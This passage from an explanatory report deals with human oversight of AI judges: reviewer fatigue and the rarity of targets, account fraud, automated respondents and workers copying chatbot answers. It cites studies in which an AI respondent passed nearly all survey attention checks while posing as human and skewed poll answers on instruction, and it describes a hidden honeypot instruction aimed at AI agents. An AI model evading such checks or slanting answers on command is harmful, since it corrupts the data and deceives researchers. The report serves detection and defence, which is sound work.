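Content moderation can distress workers as well as tire them. In the union's survey, 70% of workers had received a consent form for sensitive material from their employers, and workers described videos of people dying and animals being tortured. One said the work could leave them lethargic, sick or unable to continue. These accounts show that the work harms some workers, but not whether it leads them to make more mistakes, though someone who wants an image off the screen has a reason to decide quickly. Adding an automated judge could increase or reduce the distress. A confident judge may remove the most blatant material from the workers' queue before anyone has to see it, but it also removes the harmless pictures that used to give them a break.

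Hard cases are likely to tire people sooner than easy ones, so a builder can't assume that a safe shift length for ordinary labelling is also safe for hard cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 85% in the first hour to 78% in the fourth, the builder needs nearly 500 answers with known labels from each of those hours. No individual worker will supply that many, so the builder has to pool results across the crowd. The builder also has to compare the same workers early and late, since those who last four hours may differ from those who leave after one.

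### Misses when targets are rare

Even fresh workers miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for a target present in 50%, 10% or 1% of displays. Participants missed 7%, 16% and 30% of the targets respectively, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. Researchers call this the *low-prevalence effect* and have reproduced it many times. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Training doesn't eliminate the effect. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that expert radiologists missed a larger share of cancers in ordinary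 screening, where about 1% of cases had cancer, than in a test session where cancer was common.

People who seldom find anything stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a target. Voting may not help, because everyone in the crowd shifts in the same direction. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous "blasts" and others. When 10% of the cells were blasts, individual students missed 51.1% of them. A majority vote of seven missed even more, as expected when each person is wrong more than half the time.

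The low-prevalence effect threatens random audits of confident answers more than the escalation queue. In the earlier example of 10,000 items, the judge would have been wrong on 40% of the cases it escalated, so workers checking its answers there would see errors often. It was wrong on only 5% of the 8,000 items it kept. If an audit of 1,000 kept items contains 50 errors and reviewers miss 30% of them, the builder will estimate the judge's error rate on those items at 3.5% instead of 5%.

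An escalation queue can also have rare targets if the judge escalates at the slightest suspicion. If a safety filter forwards everything that mentions chemistry and one item in a hundred is dangerous, reviewers will approve many harmless items before they reach a dangerous one.

The effect of prevalence also depends on workers having some way to learn that targets are rare. For *How one block of trials influences the next*, Wolfe (2022) collected more than 300,000 judgments of skin moles and melanomas from 803 people on DiagnosUs, a medical labelling app. When people learned after each picture whether they were right, they missed more melanomas at 20% prevalence than at 50%. Without that feedback, prevalence made no significant difference. A block of pictures with feedback also changed how readily people reported melanoma in the next block. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification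 of blast cells*, people who began with feedback became more reluctant to report rare blasts while they were receiving it. The students in the blood-cell experiment got no feedback during the main part, but the researchers had told them how many blasts to expect.

Workers on a live queue often don't find out whether their answers were right. They may therefore estimate how common errors are mainly from the instructions and the gold questions, both of which the builder controls.

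### Making rare errors seem common

Researchers have tried many ways to stop people from missing rare targets, and most have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several: making people wait before they answer, showing them which parts of the display they hadn't looked at, and splitting the display in two. Filming people improved detection overall but didn't shrink the gap between rare and common targets. Having two people search has had mixed results. A builder can't count on a compulsory 30-second timer to solve this problem.

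Adding extra targets helps people find the real ones. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among similar shapes, with a T in 10% of the 250 real displays. In one version, they mixed in 50 extra displays, each containing a T and followed by feedback. Students then found more of the real Ts, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. A separate batch of 50 displays in the middle, half of them with a T, worked about as well. A further experiment suggested that the extra targets help more by making targets seem frequent than through the feedback.

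False alarms may not always stay so low. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms. A T is unmistakable once someone has found it, unlike a suspicious shape in a suitcase or a doubtful sentence in a chatbot's answer.

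The benefit is also narrow. When Becker and colleagues had people search for both a T and an O, the extra displays helped mainly with whichever letter appeared in them more often. If a builder seeds a review queue with invented quotations, workers may get better at noticing those but no better at noticing faulty arithmetic. The seeded errors need to cover the kinds of mistakes that matter, but builders can only seed the kinds they have thought of.

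Epping and colleagues tested a similar idea with 290 people on DiagnosUs. Two of the six authors have ties to Centaur Labs, which runs the platform. Blasts made up 20% of the unlabelled cells in every group, but either 20% or 50% of the gold images, which came with feedback. When 20% of the gold images were blasts, individual workers missed about 35–40% of the blasts. When the share was 50%, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms, so their mistakes were more evenly balanced.

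Some workers gave a probability that each cell was a blast instead of a yes or no. With gold images at 20%, averaging nine of these probabilities caught many more blasts than combining nine yes-or-no answers did. The researchers then corrected the probabilities, first for each worker and then for the crowd's average, with the formula

$$\ln\frac{f(p)}{1-f(p)} = \alpha\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta,$$

where $p$ is the original probability, $f(p)$ is the corrected one, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from the gold images. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, for instance, 40% becomes 64%.

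Correcting only the individual workers' answers raised their miss rate to nearly 60%. When blasts are rare, an unsure worker should give a probability below one half, and an average of such answers also stays below one half. But when nine people all lean cautiously the same way, the evidence is stronger than their average suggests. In one example, about 75% of the cells with an average answer between 29% and 43% were blasts. With its average corrected, the crowd missed only about 9% of blasts, with about 3% false alarms.

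This remedy is unusually cheap because it uses answers to gold questions that the customer already has. It depends on the gold questions resembling the rest of the queue, as they did here, where both came from the same image collection.

Another option is to pay bonuses for finding rare targets. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal, but a target's frequency still had a stronger effect than its reward.

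### Hours, breaks and the mix of cases

Workers paid per judgment earn less per hour when they take longer to think, and hourly pay is the most direct way to fix that. It doesn't guarantee better work, because a worker can be slow without being careful. *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, by Mao, Kamar and colleagues, found that payment schemes costing about the same could lead to differences in quality and time spent, so it is worth testing the options on the actual queue. The 6,000 judgments in the earlier example cost $750 at 12.5 cents each, but $4,500 at $15 an hour if each takes three minutes. A builder who can't afford that may do better to pay one qualified person to review each case than to pay three people to look at it briefly.

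Mixing easy items into the queue would give workers some relief and, under a piece rate, raise their hourly earnings. But if the builder adds 2,000 items on which the judge is 95% accurate to the 2,000 escalated ones, the share of the judge's answers that are wrong falls from 40% to 22.5%. Workers reviewing those answers would then be right more often if they approved them without checking. Including some easy items that the judge got wrong avoids this, and these items can also serve as seeded errors.

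There is a strong welfare case for breaks and caps on daily hours, especially for workers who handle disturbing material. In the union's survey, 11% of workers had paid "wellness time" and only 1% had a timed cap on sensitive content. Neither the survey nor Hata and colleagues' data tests whether compulsory breaks improve accuracy. Since people are poor judges of how much rest they need, a builder could assign session lengths at random and compare the results on hard gold questions. Pay would have to be the same for every session length, because a worker who loses an hour's income to a compulsory break may make it up on another platform.

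## Fake accounts and automated respondents

Sometimes another person or a piece of software does the work instead of the person who opened the account. Gold questions, better pay and shorter shifts are all based on the assumption that the account holder does the work.

### The 2018 scare on Mechanical Turk

In the summer of 2018, researchers noticed a sudden rise in poor answers on Mechanical Turk, as the Association for Psychological Science's *These Aren't the Bots You're Looking For* reported at the time. Many blamed bots, scripts that fill in forms automatically. Another possibility was that people abroad were getting into studies meant only for Americans. Citing work by Kennedy and colleagues, *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* (Hauser, Moss and colleagues, 2023) calls these people one of the largest sources of bad data on the platform.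 Some used a virtual private network (VPN), which makes an internet connection appear to come from another country. Kennedy and colleagues caught them with a picture of something whose name varies by region, such as an eggplant, according to *Quality control questions on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk)*.

Even so, Webb and Tangney concluded in 2022 that less than 3% of the responses in their Mechanical Turk sample came from humans. In a reply described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Justin Sulik and a co-author objected that Webb and Tangney had included people who never finished the survey and had treated failed attention checks as proof that a response came from software. Many people also fail these checks, as the earlier section on them showed.

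Jaffe, Moss and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots Ruining Social Science Are Not Bots at All*, investigated who was behind the bad answers in four studies spanning five years. They showed workers with a history of poor data pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, and 96% of them gave the Indian name, such as "brinjal" for eggplant. The same workers guessed a lower height for Mount Everest after seeing a low number, as people tend to do. When the researchers invited suspected bots to video interviews, they met people, many of whom spoke little English. They also found Facebook posts offering to buy and sell Mechanical Turk worker IDs. One of the researchers, Leib Litman, co-founded CloudResearch, which sells protection against such accounts, but the interviews are hard to explain unless people were running the accounts.

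A bought ID comes with its previous owner's approval rating, so a customer who requires 99% approval may admit someone who never earned it. These workers also said yes more often than no, perhaps because a yes can qualify someone for more studies. In a fallback layer, that habit would do the most damage when workers are asked "Is the AI's label correct?", since a worker who always says yes will approve every mistake. Asking workers to choose a label avoids this particular problem.

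### Accounts for rent

Labelling firms that serve AI companies check identities more carefully than Mechanical Turk did, but they also give people more reason to cheat. Outlier, owned by the labelling company Scale AI, pays different rates by country, so an American or European account is worth far more than a Kenyan or Indian one. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* traced the trade in these accounts through Facebook and WhatsApp groups. Some sellers offered already verified accounts. Other owners kept their accounts, let hidden workers use them and split the pay.

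The reporters posed as a Romanian account owner and offered workers 40% of the earnings. Six people from Kenya got in touch, and one said the owner of a Canadian account was already paying them 50%. The workers hid their location with services that make a connection appear to come from a home in the right country. The reporters also tried to buy an account. They paid $100 and the seller asked for another $50, but they never received an account.

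That failed purchase is a reason to be cautious about the size of the trade. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake accounts, and Meta removed about 40 groups and posts after the outlet reported them. Some of these sellers are probably cheating their buyers rather than the labelling firms. The firms also catch some of the fraud. A man who said he managed a team of hidden workers complained to AlgorithmWatch that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts for reasons he couldn't work out. Outlier told the reporters that every contributor must pass identity verification, but didn't directly answer whether the people who sign up do the work themselves.

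In 2025, the business magazine Inc. used internal documents and interviews with former contractors to report that spam had overrun a Scale AI project to train Google's models between March 2023 and April 2024. Landymore summarises the report in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. The spam included gibberish, false information and reasoning that contributors had generated with ChatGPT. Clients often wanted people with particular degrees, but a former manager said that nobody verified the degrees. Some contributors whom Scale AI had caught came back through a VPN. Scale AI called the story inaccurate and said it removed spam before anything reached customers. The report can't show how much bad work reached Google, but the documents do show that Scale AI had a serious problem with spam from its paid contributors.

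Fraud on this scale also happens outside AI training. *Data quality in online crowdsourced surveys* describes US federal indictments from 2025 over schemes that paid people to impersonate survey takers for market research firms.

A hidden worker may still do good work. One of the Kenyans who contacted AlgorithmWatch specialised in mathematics, and could well have been better at it than the account's owner. But the owner is the one who passed the background check, signed the non-disclosure agreement and listed any qualifications, so the customer can't rely on these for the person who sees the data. The worker's real location matters for some questions, such as whether a phrase is an insult in Canada, but not for others, such as whether a proof is correct.

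### One person with several votes

Account trading also undermines majority votes, because one person can control several accounts. Suppose five accounts label an item and one person is behind two of them. If everyone is right with probability $p$ and different people's mistakes are unrelated, the vote is right with probability

$$p\left[1-(1-p)^3\right] + (1-p)\,p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

The first term covers the cases where the person with two votes is right, so only one of the other three has to agree. The second covers the cases where that person is wrong and all three others have to be right. The total equals the accuracy of a vote of three independent workers. At 80% accuracy per person, the customer pays for a vote that should be right 94% of the time and gets one that is right 90% of the time. If one person controls three of the five accounts, that person decides every item alone.

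Formulas that weight workers by how often they agree can make this worse, because duplicate accounts always agree with each other. Hidden workers who share notes or consult the same chatbot have much the same effect, even when a different person runs each account.

### Software that passes the tests

The people in Litman's interviews were easy to mistake for bots because their answers were so poor. Current AI can give answers that look better than many people's. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested an AI respondent on standard attention checks, including instructions to follow, logic puzzles and questions designed to catch software. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials.

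Older tests used tasks that were easy for people and hard for computers. Hauser and colleagues asked workers whether the moon ever needs a haircut, because a search engine would return advice on cutting hair by horoscope. A modern chatbot can easily answer that question. Westwood argues that researchers can no longer treat a coherent response as evidence that a person wrote it. Westwood's AI respondent also followed instructions to push poll results in a chosen direction, which suggests that someone with a stake in a moderation decision could skew a review queue in the same way.

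In *Reply to Westwood* (2026), Rothschild, Barari and colleagues object that this line of research treats three different things as one:

- People use an AI tool to help with their answers.
- Software completes a survey after a person gives it the link.
- Software lives inside a managed platform, with its own account, and takes part repeatedly without a person's help.

Westwood showed that software can pass a survey's quality checks, but Rothschild and colleagues argue that building up a believable account history on a platform is much harder. Platforms such as Prolific and CloudResearch keep a lasting identity for each participant, verify devices, track behaviour across studies and look for unusual patterns in the whole pool. Litman makes a similar point in the Association for Psychological Science's article, comparing Westwood's test to taking money from a piggy bank rather than a bank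 vault.

The reply also criticises Westwood for withholding the code, which prevents other researchers from checking the result. That is a weakness, although publishing working code would also help people commit this kind of fraud. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply in May 2026. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise the company.

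The three categories are useful to a builder because each needs a different defence, but account trading makes the last two harder to tell apart. Software doesn't need to build a believable history if a fraudster can buy or rent an account that already has one. In *AI and the Future of Survey Fraud*, a CloudResearch post, Moss describes how click-farm workers, who fill in surveys in bulk for money, started using language models to get past open-ended questions. The same groups could later hand whole tasks to software. A platform might still notice a sudden change in an account's device or working pattern.

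Evidence that AI respondents had already entered a managed platform has been hard to find. Van der Stigchel and colleagues thought they had seen signs of AI respondents in response times from a Prolific study. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, they accept a critic's demonstration that those signs were insufficient as evidence, but maintain that online behavioral studies are still vulnerable.

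### Counting automated respondents

For *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 participants, in 13 groups from 10 platforms, to measure how common automated respondents are. Their detector flagged about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk and fewer than 1% of about 4,800 from the other 12 groups, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, which describes the groups as 13 companies. The study's abstract gives a range of 11–16% for Mechanical Turk.

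The flagged answers were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension. The researchers also had three AI chatbots take the survey, and the chatbots did better than people on nearly every measure, so the researchers concluded that the flagged responses probably came from old-fashioned scripts. But if the detector had missed good AI respondents, the study would have counted them among its best human participants, so its conclusion depends heavily on how well the detector works.

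In a pilot, the detector correctly identified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people. With only 124 human surveys, the true rate of false alarms could still plausibly be as high as 2.4%, so the few responses flagged outside Mechanical Turk might have come from people. The AI surveys came from only five systems, with 25 surveys each, and one of the five was Prolific's own. The pilot doesn't show how well the detector would catch software designed to avoid it.

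Prolific created the detector, funded the study and employs two of its authors, including Andrew Gordon, who led it. A third author is a former adviser to Prolific, and the others told Retraction Watch that the company hadn't paid them. The company also makes money by promising that its participants are real. Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?* offers customers double the cost, in credits, of any submission that its bot checks identify as non-human, but nothing for an AI respondent that passes those checks.

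Westwood declined an invitation to collaborate on the study. Westwood objects to Prolific's financial stake and says nobody can verify the results, because the company hasn't given outside researchers access to the detector. Natalia Pinzón, who studies the integrity of survey data and wasn't involved, called the study rigorous. The study also found very few automated respondents on most competitors' platforms, which Prolific would have had little reason to report if it had designed the study only to make itself look good.

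*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) reports higher figures from a different set of tests. On seven platforms, between 6% and 41% of participants failed, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. The Association for Psychological Science's article gives rates of 6% for Prolific, 10% for CloudResearch and 40% for Mechanical Turk.

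These are failure rates, so they include people who failed the tests by mistake. If a share $r$ of participants fail, people fail at rate $f$ and AI respondents fail at rate $d$, the share of AI respondents is

$$\frac{r-f}{d-f}.$$

These estimates assume that AI respondents always fail. If the human failure rate $f$ is 2.4%, an overall failure rate of 6% means that 3.7% of Prolific's participants are AI. But people hurrying through a paid survey at home may fail more often than people sitting in front of a researcher. If the human failure rate online is 5%, the AI share falls to about 1%, close to what Gordon and colleagues found. Mechanical Turk's figures are harder to reconcile. If 40% of participants fail and only 16% are AI, about 29% of the real people must also fail, which is possible given how badly its workers did on other tests.

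Gordon and colleagues found that differences in quality among real people mattered several times more than AI respondents or people's use of AI. This finding also suits Prolific. In an open letter, its chief executive, Bradley (2026), cites a cost of $8.26 per good respondent on platforms that manage their own participants, as Prolific does, compared with $74.43 on marketplaces that combine many sources. But Douglas and colleagues' independent comparison also found large differences in quality, so a builder should take the finding seriously regardless of who funded it.

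### From surveys to labelling queues

Both counts come from surveys, which normally accept one response from each account. If 1% of the accounts are software, about 1% of the responses come from software. But a labelling queue may let one account complete thousands of items, and software can work all night. If one account in 100 is software and it labels 20 times as many items as each of the others, it supplies about 17% of the labels.

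In the running example, the judge escalated 2,000 items on which it would have been right 60% of the time. Suppose one worker reviews each item, people are right 85% of the time, and the software runs on the same model as the judge and gives the same answers the judge would have given.

| Labels that come from software | Errors among 2,000 escalated items |
|---|---|
| None | 300 |
| 1% | 305 |
| 17% | 385 |

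Automated respondents barely matter at 1%, but at 17% they undo more than a sixth of the 500 corrections an all-human crowd would have made. Limiting how many items one account can label is a simple defence, though a fraudster can get round it more easily with 40 accounts than with one. A builder who looks only at the share of suspicious accounts will miss the problem, so it is better to track the share of labels from the busiest accounts.

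### What identity checks establish

Platforms now check identity at several points. *How Prolific detects bots and AI in online research* (Denison, 2025) describes live ID checks, screening when people join and automated detection during studies. Each check tests for something fairly narrow, even when it works perfectly.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| ID check at sign-up | A real person with that document opened the account | Who is using it today |
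| Location check | The connection appears to come from the right country | Whether the worker is there |
| Account history | The account's earlier work was acceptable to customers | Whether the account has changed hands, and how its user does on hard cases |
| Repeat ID check during work | The owner is present at that moment | Who does the rest of the work |
| Bot detection | A person seems to be operating the page | Where that person's answers come from |

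Repeat identity checks are the most direct defence against rented accounts. If a platform checks at random during 5% of an account's sessions, someone renting the account has about a 64% chance of facing at least one check in 20 sessions, though an owner who is nearby could help them pass. The vendor has to run these checks, and the comparisons of devices and behaviour that Rothschild and colleagues describe, because a single customer sees too little of each account's activity. A builder can ask the vendor how often it repeats identity checks and whether it looks for accounts that share a device or payment details.

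Stricter checks also exclude honest people. The eggplant test can fail an American who grew up in India. According to Inc., Scale AI's guidelines told managers to reject or remove contributors from whole countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. This penalizes honest workers for other people's fraud and gives them a reason to rent an account elsewhere. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found that removing bogus respondents generally improves data but that no one method does it reliably.

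Some fraud will get through, so the builder should store the account ID with every label. When a platform bans an account, the builder can find the items it labeled, send them for a new review and remove the old labels from any training data. This is impossible if the pipeline stores only the final majority vote.

Even if a platform could guarantee who was at the screen for every item, that person might not know enough to judge the case, or might get the answer from a chatbot. In *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, Lin (2026) warns that when an AI tool shapes how someone reaches an answer, the result looks human but carries the model's distortions. Prolific verifies its participants' identities, but some still get help from ChatGPT. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) examined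 the chat histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT every week and found that 68% had used it to help with at least one study.

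## Workers who ask an AI for the answer

The 68% that Sehgal and colleagues found covers only weekly ChatGPT users and counts anyone who had used it in even one study, so it doesn't show how common undisclosed AI use is. Someone building an oversight system needs to know what share of the answers in the queue come from a chatbot and how much those answers change the final label.

### Estimates from written answers

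For *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers $1 per summary to condense the abstracts of medical papers into about 100 words. The workers did this around 1 June 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. To spot AI-written summaries, the researchers trained a small model on summaries by ChatGPT and on summaries that people had written for an earlier study, before ChatGPT existed. The model classified 97–99% of its test examples correctly. GPTZero, a general-purpose AI detector, recognised only six of ten ChatGPT summaries.

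Of the workers' 46 summaries, the model classified 21 (46%) as more likely written by AI than by a human. It gave 15 of the 46 (33%) at least a 98% probability of being AI-written. With so few summaries, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 61%. The researchers' keystroke logs provided a partial check. Workers had typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the model classified all five as human-written.

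The same group then repeated the task on Prolific with more than 160 workers. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) estimates that about a third of the summaries came from AI. Two of the paper's six authors worked for Prolific. The choice of task probably raised both estimates, since the researchers picked summarising partly because it is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot.

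A second Prolific experiment, with 720 workers, tested ways to discourage AI use. Some workers got a gentle request to summarise "in your own words", and others got a direct instruction not to use AI, with a warning about monitoring. The researchers also made copying harder for some workers by showing the abstract as an image or disabling copy and paste. The table gives the estimated share of AI summaries.

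| Instruction | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| "In your own words" | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Told not to use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

The direct instruction did little by itself, but together with an obstacle it cut AI use by more than 40%. The gentle request had no significant effect overall. Each group had only about 80 workers, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

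Workers were also reluctant to admit using ChatGPT. In the second experiment, 31 people revealed that they had used it by finishing impossibly fast or pasting in stray text from its web page, but only 11 of them said so afterwards.

The 34% figure in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) therefore looks like a minimum. It is the share of participants who said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended survey questions. The researchers surveyed about 800 Prolific users and promised that admitting to AI use wouldn't affect their chances of joining future studies, according to *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024). About a quarter said they used AI sometimes, and fewer than 10% said they used it very often. The 34% is close to the estimate from the summaries, but it counts people who had ever used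 AI for such questions, so the share of *answers* written with AI could be much lower.

Christoforou, Demartini and Otterbacher (2024), in *Generative AI in Crowdwork for Web and Social Media Research*, surveyed workers on the crowd platforms Mechanical Turk, Prolific and Clickworker at two points in time. Reported AI use didn't change between the two surveys, but Mechanical Turk workers reported using it much more often than workers on the other two platforms.

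Even on Prolific, the rate varies a lot between tasks. In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) found that 45% of participants copied or pasted on a pilot-study page that contained an open question. Some answers plainly came from a chatbot, including one with the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". In the main study, the researchers disabled copying and pasting and added several bot checks, and only 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste. A few participants who had passed the checks still submitted identical nonsense.

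*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowds, 44 had seen AI use in their data. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had seen it, which suggests that some less experienced researchers had missed it. People who were worried about the problem were probably also more likely to take part. Nine respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

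Of the 44 who had seen AI use, 41 had expected it and 31 had taken precautions, most often a warning or an attention check. When they suspected AI use, 57% excluded the answers and 14% kept them without any special treatment. People who use a dataset may therefore not know that it contains AI answers, even if its owner does.

### Contractors on AI training projects

Contractors hired by labelling firms for their expertise also use chatbots. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, an article on the technology news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) interviewed three contractors who worked on OpenAI projects. Some of these projects have more than ten thousand workers. Two of the contractors said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. One called it the surest way to be removed quickly and said that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught.

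One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they said was their termination letter, which cited the "authenticity" of their work. They told Cox that they had needed "a little boost" and felt no joy in the work. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, said its contracts prohibit using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task. These accounts don't show how common AI use is, because nobody said how many people were removed or went undetected.

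The instructions to reviewers, who check other contractors' work, show how hard it is to detect AI use. According to an internal document, reviewers must not use GPTZero or similar tools because these are unreliable. Instead, they have to judge the overall pattern, looking for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. They must not tell a contractor what made them suspicious, since that would make AI use easier to hide.

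Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies. This person said they either chose between AI answers at random, without looking at them, or deliberately picked the worst one to sabotage the training. Checking for AI use would not catch this contractor, whose choices don't come from a chatbot. A builder who removes every worker who copies an AI will still have to check that the rest are trying to give the right answer.

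### Answers that are only a click

Almost all of this evidence concerns written answers. A worker on an escalated case often only has to click "allowed" or "not allowed", and a click copied from a chatbot looks the same as one the worker thought about, with no odd phrases or dashes for a reviewer to notice. The detection methods that Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025) evaluated for crowdsourced surveys also target open-ended answers.

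The journal version of the Prolific study, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, predicts that workers will use AI for multiple-choice questions and image labelling if they don't already. Direct measurements are rare. The closest comes from *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), for which Aquilina, Li and Lin recruited people on Prolific to read Reddit posts and choose how distressed each author seemed: not at all, mildly, or moderately or worse. Workers who saw any distress also chose whether the author was seeking support. These judgments required no writing. The researchers told workers not to use AI, blocked known AI browsing agents and had the task page flag anyone who copied the text of a post.

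During the practice round, the page flagged 38% of the people who began the study, and the researchers didn't let them continue. A flag suggests AI use but doesn't prove it. Some people may have been flagged for copying a phrase into a dictionary or search engine, while others may have used AI without being flagged by photographing the screen with a phone. But a worker who only has to click has few ordinary reasons to copy a post, so the figure suggests that AI use is common in labelling too. At that rate, a builder who turned away everyone flagged would have to recruit about 161 people to keep 100.

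The usual defences also work differently when workers answer by clicking. Blocking paste has no effect because the worker has nothing to paste. Blocking copying or showing the case as an image still makes it harder to consult an AI, but current chatbots can read screenshots. According to the journal article, builders who disable copying also lose one of the best signs of who is using AI.

Completion times are mixed evidence of AI use. In the Prolific summary experiment, people who admitted using AI finished in about 22% less time than the others, but the suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's survey seemed to take longer. Pasting a short case into a chatbot and waiting for a reply may take as long as reading the case.

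A *honeypot* can catch some of the copying. It is an instruction that software can read but people can't see, such as white text on a white background. Rilla and colleagues hid an instruction to include the word "hazelnut", and 1.6% of participants did. In a labelling task, the hidden instruction could be to give a particular wrong label. But a worker who sends the AI a screenshot won't copy the hidden text, and Rilla and colleagues warn that advanced AI agents may recognise such traps and ignore them. The hidden text could also mislead blind workers who use screen readers.

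### Comparing labels across workers

You can't tell from a single label where it came from, but a worker's labels on a hundred items contain a pattern. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) tests statistically whether an AI's labels can be told apart from those of human annotators. The most developed method for finding out which workers are copying is from Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. A builder can use it without knowing the correct answers, by labeling the same items with an AI and then looking for agreement between workers that the AI's labels can't explain.

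Suppose an AI has labelled 100 comments as toxic, but only 60 of them are. Two workers judge the comments for themselves, and each is right 80% of the time. They will agree on 68% of the comments. If we instead compare one worker's label for one comment with the other's label for a different comment, the labels will match only 51% of the time, by coincidence. The 17-point gap exists because both workers responded to what each comment contained.

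A worker who copies the AI will call all 100 comments toxic. Their labels match an honest worker's 56% of the time on the same comment, and also 56% of the time on different comments, so the gap is zero. The method repeats this comparison for each label the AI gives and averages the results:

$$\text{score} = \sum_k P(\text{AI says } k)\,\bigl[\,P(\text{match, same item} \mid k) - P(\text{match, different items} \mid k)\,\bigr].$$

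In this simplest version, two labels "match" if they are identical. A worker who labels at random also scores about zero, so the method would probably catch Cox's contractor on days when the contractor chose without looking.

Simple agreement between workers can't identify those who copy an AI's answers. In one dataset of preferences between chatbot answers, GPT-4's labels matched an expert's more closely than two experts' labels matched each other. A builder who ranked workers by agreement could have put someone who copied GPT-4 above a genuine expert.

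To test the method, Zhang, Pang and colleagues took real labels from Mechanical Turk and Prolific workers and replaced some workers with simulated cheaters. Some cheaters copied GPT-4, some chose at random, and some nearly always gave the most common label. The table shows how often a randomly chosen real worker scored higher than a randomly chosen cheater, which would be 0.50 by chance.

| Labelling task | Simple agreement | Dawid–Skene weighting | Comparison that accounts for AI labels |
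|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Offensive comments | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Toxic comments | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Preferred chatbot answer | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

The new method's advantage is largest on the chatbot answers, the task most like checking an AI's work. The method is also steadier on that task. In the worst tenth of runs, its score fell to 0.77 or lower, while the Dawid–Skene score fell to 0.41 or lower, which means that Dawid–Skene rated cheaters above real workers more often than not. On most of the tasks and models tested, AI labels for half the items were enough to beat the same comparison without AI labels.

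These results may be somewhat optimistic, because the simulated cheaters copied GPT-4 and the researchers' labels also came from GPT-4. When the two came from different models, the copied labels often still agreed with people's labels in ways the researchers' labels couldn't explain, which makes copying harder to spot. Zhang, Pang and colleagues suggest scoring each worker against several popular models and keeping the lowest score. In an escalation queue, the builder already has the judge's labels, but workers are more likely to use a public chatbot, so the builder should also collect labels from a few of those.

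The method works best against people who copy everything. Someone who copies a third of the items loses only about a third of their score, which is easy to mistake for normal variation. The researchers also show that a worker who blends their own opinion with the AI's can score higher than an honest one. They expect the method to become less reliable if AI clearly surpasses people on a task, because the agreement left after accounting for the AI may then consist of mistakes that people share.

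A low score is a reason to look more closely at a worker, but weak grounds for dismissal. Suppose 100 workers in a crowd of 1,000 are copying answers from an AI, and a score catches 60 of them while flagging 10% of the honest workers. The builder will then have a list of 150 people, 90 of them honest. Giving everyone on the list some hard gold questions that popular chatbots get wrong would help separate the two groups.

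### What copying does to a majority vote

Suppose five workers vote on each escalated yes-or-no case. A worker who thinks independently is right 70% of the time, and the judge would be right on 60% of these cases. If no worker copies, the majority-vote formula from earlier gives an accuracy of about 84%.

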